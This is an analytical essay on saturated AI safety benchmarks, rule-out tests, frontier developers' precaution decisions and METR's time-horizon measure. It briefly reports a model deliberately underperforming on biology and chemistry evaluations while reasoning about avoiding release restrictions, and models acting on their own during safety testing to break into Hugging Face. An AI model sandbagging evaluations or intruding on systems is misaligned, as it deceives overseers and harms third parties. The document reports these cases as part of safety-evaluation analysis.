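Time is a bigger problem than money. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so even an eight-week trial that began when the first model was released would have ended at about the time the second came out.

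Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks to check new models between trials. The trials would show how well benchmark scores predict how much a model actually helps people. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial finds a need for them, because good safeguards take months to build. His plan depends on being able to reverse a release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. The decision to release a downloadable model therefore has to rest on the evidence available beforehand.

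## Is a saturated safety test itself a reason to act?

Before releasing a model, a developer needs some reason to think it isn't dangerous. Low test scores have often provided one, because a model that fails a simplified version of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the real thing. When models start to pass the test, developers lose that reason, which may have been their main one, even though nobody has shown that the models can cause harm. This is the best objection to treating saturation as weak evidence.

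### How a rule-out test works

A rule-out test uses tasks that any model with a particular dangerous capability should be able to do, so a score below the pass mark is strong evidence that a model lacks that capability. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model has it, because causing harm also takes skills that the test leaves out. Similarly, someone who can't swim 50 metres can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim 50 metres couldn't cross it either.

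Suppose developers test 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous capability. Nineteen of those 20 pass the test, and so do 64 of the other 80.

| Result | Models with the capability | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Pass | 19 | 64 | 23% |

A pass barely changes the estimated risk, raising it from 20% before the test to 23%. But a developer that had counted on a fail was planning for a risk of 6%, so the difference between 6% and 23% matters more to its plans.

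As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass, until a pass carries no information and the estimate stays at 20%. The test is then exhausted, which can happen before it saturates in the usual sense, because models only have to clear the pass mark. For example, a test of how much a model can speed up a program may still show which of two models is better long after it has stopped ruling anything out.

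A fail is also uninformative if the model did not try. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found the model deliberately underperforming on some questions, including in biology and chemistry. In some cases the model mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release in its written reasoning.

### Claude Opus 4 and safeguards without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that its safety policy requires it to strengthen a model's protections unless the company has established that the model is well below a capability threshold. For Opus 4, that threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

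The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 protections but could not rule it out. Anthropic therefore switched them on as a precaution.

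The measures were narrow. Separate AI models read requests and answers and blocked certain harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around these filters. It also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store it. The model's files are so large that these limits give staff time to notice someone copying them. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

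Anthropic could act quickly because it had started building the protections after Sonnet 3.7, before any test result required them. A developer that starts only when a test saturates has to either delay the release or release the model without the protections.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

Nine months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described the automated tests for a different threshold as mostly saturated and no longer useful for ruling out that the model had crossed it. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

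In one test, the model had to make machine-learning code run faster. The pass mark was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the available software, rather than the model, was limiting some results.

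Oddly, Opus 4.6 narrowly missed the pass mark on an easier test, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks when it needed 22.5. This is little reassurance, because OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that many of its most difficult tasks were faulty.

The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on software and tools would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either had an easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

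METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this survey evidence weak. The lowest likelihood staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk. One of them never directly said that the model fell short, so METR thought "15 of 16" more accurate.

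Sixteen people are also too few to represent a large company. Even if they had been a random sample and all had clearly said no, as many as 17% of all staff could have said yes (at 95% confidence).

METR still agreed that a catastrophe caused by Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. The evidence from public use did not exist in February, when Anthropic had to decide. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar judgement at the time of the release in *Claude Opus 4.6*, on the blog thezvi. He thought releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct but the process behind the decision was breaking down.

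Anthropic called its position a "gray zone". As well as using the survey, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work and on the safeguards against this. Its policy required such a report only for models over the threshold, but Anthropic had promised one for every leading model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on subjective judgements of capability. This was a sensible response to a saturated test, because the company did the extra safety work whether or not the model was over the threshold.

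### OpenAI and a model that might be able to hack

OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week. Under its policy, OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or can automatically find and exploit important software flaws. OpenAI used three benchmarks as early warnings, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. On the most realistic of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

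OpenAI described passing all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the other two benchmarks covered isolated puzzles and flaws in web applications. There was also evidence against a High rating. The security company Irregular tried the model on CyScenarioBench, a test of attacks with several stages, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI still applied the safeguards for a High model, monitoring conversations, sending some risky requests to a weaker model and requiring heavy users of the riskiest functions to prove their identity.

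The decision to add safeguards can depend on the choice of test. If OpenAI had used CyScenarioBench to rule out the High level, GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed it, and the company could have released the model without the new safeguards.

Outsiders can easily mistake a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, OpenAI said only that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and could not rule it out. A planner who read only Altman's post might have overestimated the danger.

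### Are upper bounds running out?

In 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity argued that these cases were part of a general trend. The researcher expected that if AI kept improving at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved most of the tasks and there were too few failures to show where its limit was. A planner could not use this test to find out whether the model could do a week's work alone.

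New tests are expensive. The METR researcher considered adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each and having two specialists attempt every task for comparison. That would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could easily cost more than $1 million, not including task design. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA cost about $100,000. A large AI company can afford the higher price, but a university group usually can't.

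Time may be the tighter limit. Twenty specialists working full time could finish the 3,200 hours in four weeks, but first somebody has to find them and write and check the tasks. By then, newer models may already be able to pass the test.

Cyber tests are even more saturated. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic wrote that its cyber tests could no longer track progress, and promised harder tests and more monitoring for misuse. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so it was not obliged to act when the tests saturated. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

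A harder cyber test needs software flaws that nobody has published, since a model might already know the published ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* puts the price of one serious unpublished flaw at $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone. The test's developers would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

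Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Many shared a single connection with a usage limit. Access was voluntary, so they also depended on the companies' goodwill. The article appeared a week after OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A test just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

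The forecast for mid-2027 is plausible for software and hacking, where tests have become saturated fastest. It is less convincing for biology, where some tests with human participants are not yet saturated. Anthropic treats its virology planning trial as ruling out the next danger level if plans average more than 1.8 critical failures. Plans made with Opus 4.6 and with the later Claude Mythos Preview averaged more than twice that many, although Opus 4.6 had passed all six of the company's automated tests in computational biology.

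The METR researcher also pointed out that even a new test may not be reassuring, because an accurate test should stop ruling out danger if the models become dangerous. Anyone who expects a good test always to be reassuring is assuming that the models are harmless.

### Can harder tests or outside reviewers fill the gap?

Harder tests can restore an upper bound for a while. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. This is evidence that models still lacked a skill important to automating AI research. But the method is slow because people had to judge the designs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *AI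 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Outside review can replace scores with a broader judgement. Reviewers see internal documents, question staff and look for gaps in the company's argument. METR's criticism of the survey and a later disagreement both show that this can work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

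However, reviews take time. METR started its official review of the February risk report on 6 March and finished in late April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR published its view of the July models in November.

Reviewers may also be unable to share what they find. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the first review, but did not. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

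### The problem of a permanent alarm

If every saturated test counted as a sign of danger, the warning would soon be permanent, because models rarely lose abilities from one generation to the next and a saturated test will usually stay saturated. Precautions have already persisted across releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under the same protections as Opus 4, and in March 2026 OpenAI extended its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

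A safeguard can reasonably stay in place permanently, just as a bank keeps its vault locked without evidence of a robbery. A permanent state of emergency is harder to defend, because people stop responding to it and other work suffers.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and rival companies to act (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. That uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to protect its own models, but it was a weak argument for asking a whole industry to do the same.

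Anthropic then revised its policy in February 2026. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry, and set public safety goals that it described as non-binding. It also promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Saturated tests were only one reason for the change, along with slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone. Still, the episode shows that ambiguous results can lead to looser commitments as well as stricter ones.

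A fair objection is that a developer shouldn't be able to choose a test, watch its model pass and then announce that passing meant nothing. If a pass never has consequences, the test can only support a release. The precautions for Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex avoid this problem because each company accepted the burden of extra safeguards without claiming to have found the danger.

### Which response does an exhausted test support?

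When a safety test saturates, building a better one is nearly always justified. The developer has lost a source of information, and a new test takes few resources compared with what is at stake in the decisions that depend on it. The new test should be ready before the old one saturates, which means commissioning it while models are still failing the old one.

Stronger safeguards are justified when the possible harm is severe and no other good evidence rules the capability out. In the earlier cost calculation, a small precaution was worth taking above a 10% probability of danger, and reorganising an institute only above 25%. In the example of the 100 models, a model that fails the test has a 6% chance of being dangerous, which justifies neither response. A model that passes has a 23% chance, which justifies the precaution but not the reorganisation. These numbers are invented, and because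 23% is close to 25%, a slightly more serious hazard could justify the reorganisation too. But whenever safeguards are much cheaper than a new strategy, they are justified at a lower probability.

The best safeguards to add in response to a saturated test are narrow and easy to reverse, like the filters on Opus 4. The developer should also state what evidence would allow it to remove them. A saturated test can't supply that evidence, so without a better test, safeguards meant to be temporary will stay in place by default.

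One saturated test is not enough to justify a change of strategy, such as moving an institute from long-term research to emergency work. Such a change requires positive evidence of the hazard, for example a trial in which people succeed at a dangerous task far more often with AI than without it, or an agent that breaks into a defended network. Several saturated tests of the same skill add little to the evidence from one, because their results are not independent.

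If harder tests, human trials and outside reviews also fall behind new models, planners can no longer count on a warning before a dangerous capability arrives. They then have good reason to move effort towards protections that work whether or not the capability is present, such as security against theft and the control methods in Hobbhahn's plan. By late 2026, cybersecurity was the field closest to this general loss of measurement. In biology, and in the parts of AI research that depend on judgement, some tests could still show that a model fell short.

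## Do unsolved benchmarks justify relaxing short-timeline priorities?

Some people infer from models still failing a test that very powerful AI is some way off and slow work can continue. This inference can be stronger than the one drawn from saturation. In the earlier example, saturation of the weak test raised a 20% estimate only to 24%, but if the test remained unsolved, the estimate fell to 8%. A planner can therefore give little weight to saturated benchmarks and still treat unsolved ones as evidence that there is more time.

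### The case for taking comfort

By Chollet's criterion, AGI has not arrived as long as people can still create tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI, but this doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. Low ARC scores had helped persuade Chollet that progress towards AGI had stalled, until o3's result changed his mind.

Testing models on a fixed set of unsolved problems can also correct the impression that headlines give, because the results include failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

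Some people who expect AGI to take decades don't rely on low benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who considers benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Neither new records nor low scores are strong evidence for or against that argument.

### How long FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted

Many people expected FrontierMath Tier 4 to remain unsolved for a long time. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically condensing several weeks of research into one question with an answer a program could check. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

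That outlet puts the best score at the July 2025 launch at about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Of the later scores, the May figure comes from AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*, and the rest come from Epoch AI's posts and from press reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

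| Date | System | Score | Months before saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 14 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 11 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 8 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 6 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 4 |
| June 2026 (revised test) | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 3 |
| September 2026 (revised test) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 0 |

Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September, when Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

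The revision explains part of the jump between May and June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, so at most 31 of the original 50 were sound. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems in March, for a score of 38%. If all 18 were sound, the model had already solved at least 58% of the sound problems, and a planner reassured by the 38% score was relying partly on errors in the test.

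### What forecasters expected

After GPT-5.4 Pro's result, bettors in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the best score by the end of 2026 would most likely be 60 to 70%, and gave a 4% chance of 90% or more. On the original test, a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored at most 65%. The bettors may have been extrapolating from scores that were lowered by errors in the test.

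Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's review covers a survey in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, main tiers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
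| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 points. But they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and some benchmarks do remain unsolved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved as "No".

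Forecasts of real achievements in mathematics were too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. If the chance was the same every year, that implied about 6% for the first year. By September 2026, 量子位 had reported that GPT-6 Astra was solving such problems.

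Planners should use forecasts rather than the current score, and allow for progress being faster than forecast. In December 2024, o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a month after a best score of 2% had seemed to leave plenty of time. The median forecaster correctly expected about 40% by the end of 2025.

### Sudden progress and hidden ability

A model can improve steadily while its benchmark score stays near zero. Suppose a problem takes 30 independent steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time will almost never solve it. At 90% per step, the model solves 4% of such problems, at 99% it solves 74%, and at 99.9% it solves 97%. Someone who watches only the score sees no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

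ARC-AGI-1 followed a similar pattern. ARC Prize noted that OpenAI's GPT models took four years to get from 0% to 5%, and o3 reached 75.7% later the same year. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to almost 100% in six months, helped by a better harness. The Erdős problems are also being solved quickly. All 68 were open in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

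Astra's official score on the Erdős problems also understated its ability, because each attempt had a budget of only $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five problems instead of two when it had larger budgets and several attempts. Models also had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof required 1.2 million lines of Lean, so a model could find a proof and still score nothing because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

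Sometimes a model has an ability that nobody has tried to use. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a report that two existing models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, could prove one of the results in an ordinary chat. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of Epoch AI's unsolved research problems in its first evaluation, but later solved one.

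Tests of public models also don't measure what unreleased models can do. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results the company began publishing in October to an internal model.

### Hazards that don't need the missing skill

A model can be dangerous in one field while it fails tests in another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. That overstates its skill, since its score fell to 39% on a version without historical software flaws. In the same launch tables, Astra scored lowest of the listed models on Humanity's Last Exam, but that result is not evidence that it is bad at hacking.

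In the survey for 2025, forecasters predicted FrontierMath results almost exactly but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it. A developer can raise a rating as a precaution, so this doesn't prove that the danger was present, but predicting mathematics scores accurately had not helped the forecasters foresee the change.

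### When a low score does reassure

A low score is good evidence of safety when causing the harm requires the task the model failed, and when the evaluators tried hard to get the model to succeed. Anthropic's virology planning trial comes close to meeting these conditions, because an attacker needs a workable plan and plans made with Claude Mythos Preview still had far more critical failures than the company's limit of 1.8.

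This evidence supports a judgement about Mythos Preview, but it leaves little margin for the next model. The average fell from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and another improvement of the same size would lower it to 2.0. Planners also need to know whether a safeguard could be ready by then.

Low scores from downloadable models can give more warning. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with unpublished solutions. The best system solved nine, but every answer from the one built on Kimi K3, a downloadable model, had major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a lag of at least ten months in this field. Epoch AI had measured a lag of only about four months across general benchmarks. If a hazard requires a model that criminals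 can run without a company's safeguards, the lag gives defenders time to prepare after the leading models become capable.

### Comparing warning time with building time

Warning time is the time between a result and the arrival of the hazard. Let T be the number of months until a test saturates, L the further months until the hazard arrives, and R the months needed to build a protection. A planner who starts now will finish in time if:

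T + L ≥ R

If a safety measure takes 18 months to build, and AI progresses on the relevant test at the same pace as on FrontierMath Tier 4, the latest safe date to start building depends on how soon the hazard follows saturation. FrontierMath is only a stand-in for that test, since solving its problems harms nobody.

| Hazard arrives | Latest safe start | State of the test at that date |
|---|---|---|
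| At saturation, September 2026 | March 2025 | not yet launched |
| 12 months later | March 2026 | best score 38% |
| 24 months later | March 2027 | saturated for six months |

A planner who waited for saturation would finish six months late if the lag were 12 months and six months early if it were 24. Even with a 12-month lag, the planner could wait for saturation before starting a measure that takes three months, such as extending an existing filter to a new subject.

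A real planner doesn't know T or L in advance, and planning for the most likely date is a mistake when being late is much worse than being early. In the earlier calculation, a precaution that required few resources was worth taking once the hazard was 10% likely. If such a precaution takes 18 months and the planner sees a 10% chance that the hazard will arrive within that time, the planner should start now, even if the median forecast is five years away. An unsolved benchmark justifies waiting only if it lowers that probability below the 10% threshold.

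### Tests that remained unsolved in late 2026

Models still fail many tests, including some that people find easy. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten forecasts its author made in January. By August, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author knew of no AI that had organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish, and thought poor reliability and judgement would cause serious problems in such a project.

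| Task | Latest result in 2026 | What the failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tests of its own work | none of six models met the employee standard (November) | AI cannot yet replace its researchers |
| Harvey LAB, legal work | best score 27.4% | lawyers still have to finish the work |
| Erdős problems | 3% within the budget (September), 17 of 68 solved by any means (October) | hard open problems are not yet routine |
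| A 100-guest wedding | no known success (August) | long projects with many people remain hard |

By Chollet's criterion, the wedding is enough to show that AGI had not arrived by August, but it is little evidence of how long that will remain true. The January forecaster thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but did not automatically raise the probability of extreme outcomes. Most of the milestones were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

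None of these failures justifies delaying cybersecurity work, because a model can find a software flaw without being able to plan a wedding or finish a contract. Epoch AI's tests are more relevant to the automation of AI research, since an AI that replaced researchers would have to do their ordinary work. The failures give some support to projects that are useful only if full automation is several years away, such as training new researchers. But they don't justify postponing preparations for faster AI progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress is already speeding up without full automation.

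AI systems may again score near zero on ARC-AGI-4, which is due in early 2027. That would not justify delaying a safety measure that takes a year to build, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so quickly.

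## Are measures without a fixed ceiling better triggers?

A measure of AI progress that never saturated would need tasks that don't run out and units that mean the same at every level. The high jump has both, since officials can always raise the bar and a centimetre means the same at two metres as at one. METR's time horizon and several newer measures come closer to this than an ordinary benchmark does, so a planner can set a threshold well above what any current model achieves.

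### How METR measures a time horizon

If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions as the AI.
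2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task about six times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

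It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, against the logarithm of task length. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. METR (2026) gives the equation in an analysis of its own method, and it simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

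Suppose the best fit for an invented model is h = 4 hours and β = 1.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The gap can be much wider in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

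The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often misread as how long an AI can work on its own, but AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task might take a regular member of staff much less time. A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

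### The trend and the shortage of long tasks

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has grown faster since.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
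| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The two numbers are consistent, since doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February would give about 46 hours in September. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

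The individual estimates are much less certain than the table suggests. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide, about 5 to 66 hours, because METR lacked harder tasks. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed how unreliable the figure was.

In January 2026, METR (2026) tried to fix the shortage of long tasks by enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None took longer than 30 hours. If all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and β was 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 21 of them and a model with a 64-hour horizon about 28, a difference of only seven tasks for a fourfold difference in horizon. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16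 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks in November, so the measure works again for now, but someone has to keep producing longer tasks.

When long tasks are scarce, the result also depends heavily on which tasks METR includes and how it fits the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

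### How much do these errors matter for a trigger?

An error in the horizon matters to a planner to the extent that it moves a date. Because the horizon grows exponentially, a large error in its level may move that date only modestly.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's calculation with allowances for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is about 4.3 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task really takes half as long as METR estimates, horizons of two and four hours become one and two, which is still one doubling.

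However, a task's difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the working time it takes people. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The error is larger for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's would lag the extrapolation by about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing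 more slowly than the extrapolation, so the lag may be longer. METR's tasks have clear instructions and are marked automatically, and METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier work.

The time horizon can therefore be used to estimate roughly when AI will manage long, well-specified software tasks, but it is a poor basis for a trigger that depends on whether the horizon is 12 or 20 hours.

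### One scale for many benchmarks

Another way around saturation is to join benchmarks together, so that harder ones take over as easier ones fill up. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on a single scale in this way. The underlying method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

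expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

In an invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The old one has a difficulty of 0 and the new one a difficulty of 2.9.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| Model B | 95% | 50% | 2.9 |
| Model C | 99.7% | 95% | 5.9 |

Model C scores barely higher than Model B on the old benchmark but clearly higher on the new one. Model B's scores on both tests connect the two scales. On the joint scale, C is about as far above B as B is above A.

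A single scale makes sense only if scores on different tests rise together, and they largely do. Claude Mythos Preview scored 98% on olympiad mathematics, compared with 42% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 13 points higher on software repair, and the people it helped made fewer critical errors in virology plans. Leaked programming questions could not have produced all three gains.

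Improvement across many unrelated benchmarks is the best argument that they carry real information. Any one score might reflect leaked questions, faulty marking or a harness that happens to suit the model, but those faults differ from test to test. If a model improves on twenty tests in unrelated subjects, the simplest explanation is that it has become more capable in general, and it will probably do better on a test that nobody has written yet. A planner who dismisses each benchmark separately, even for good reasons, would miss this pattern.

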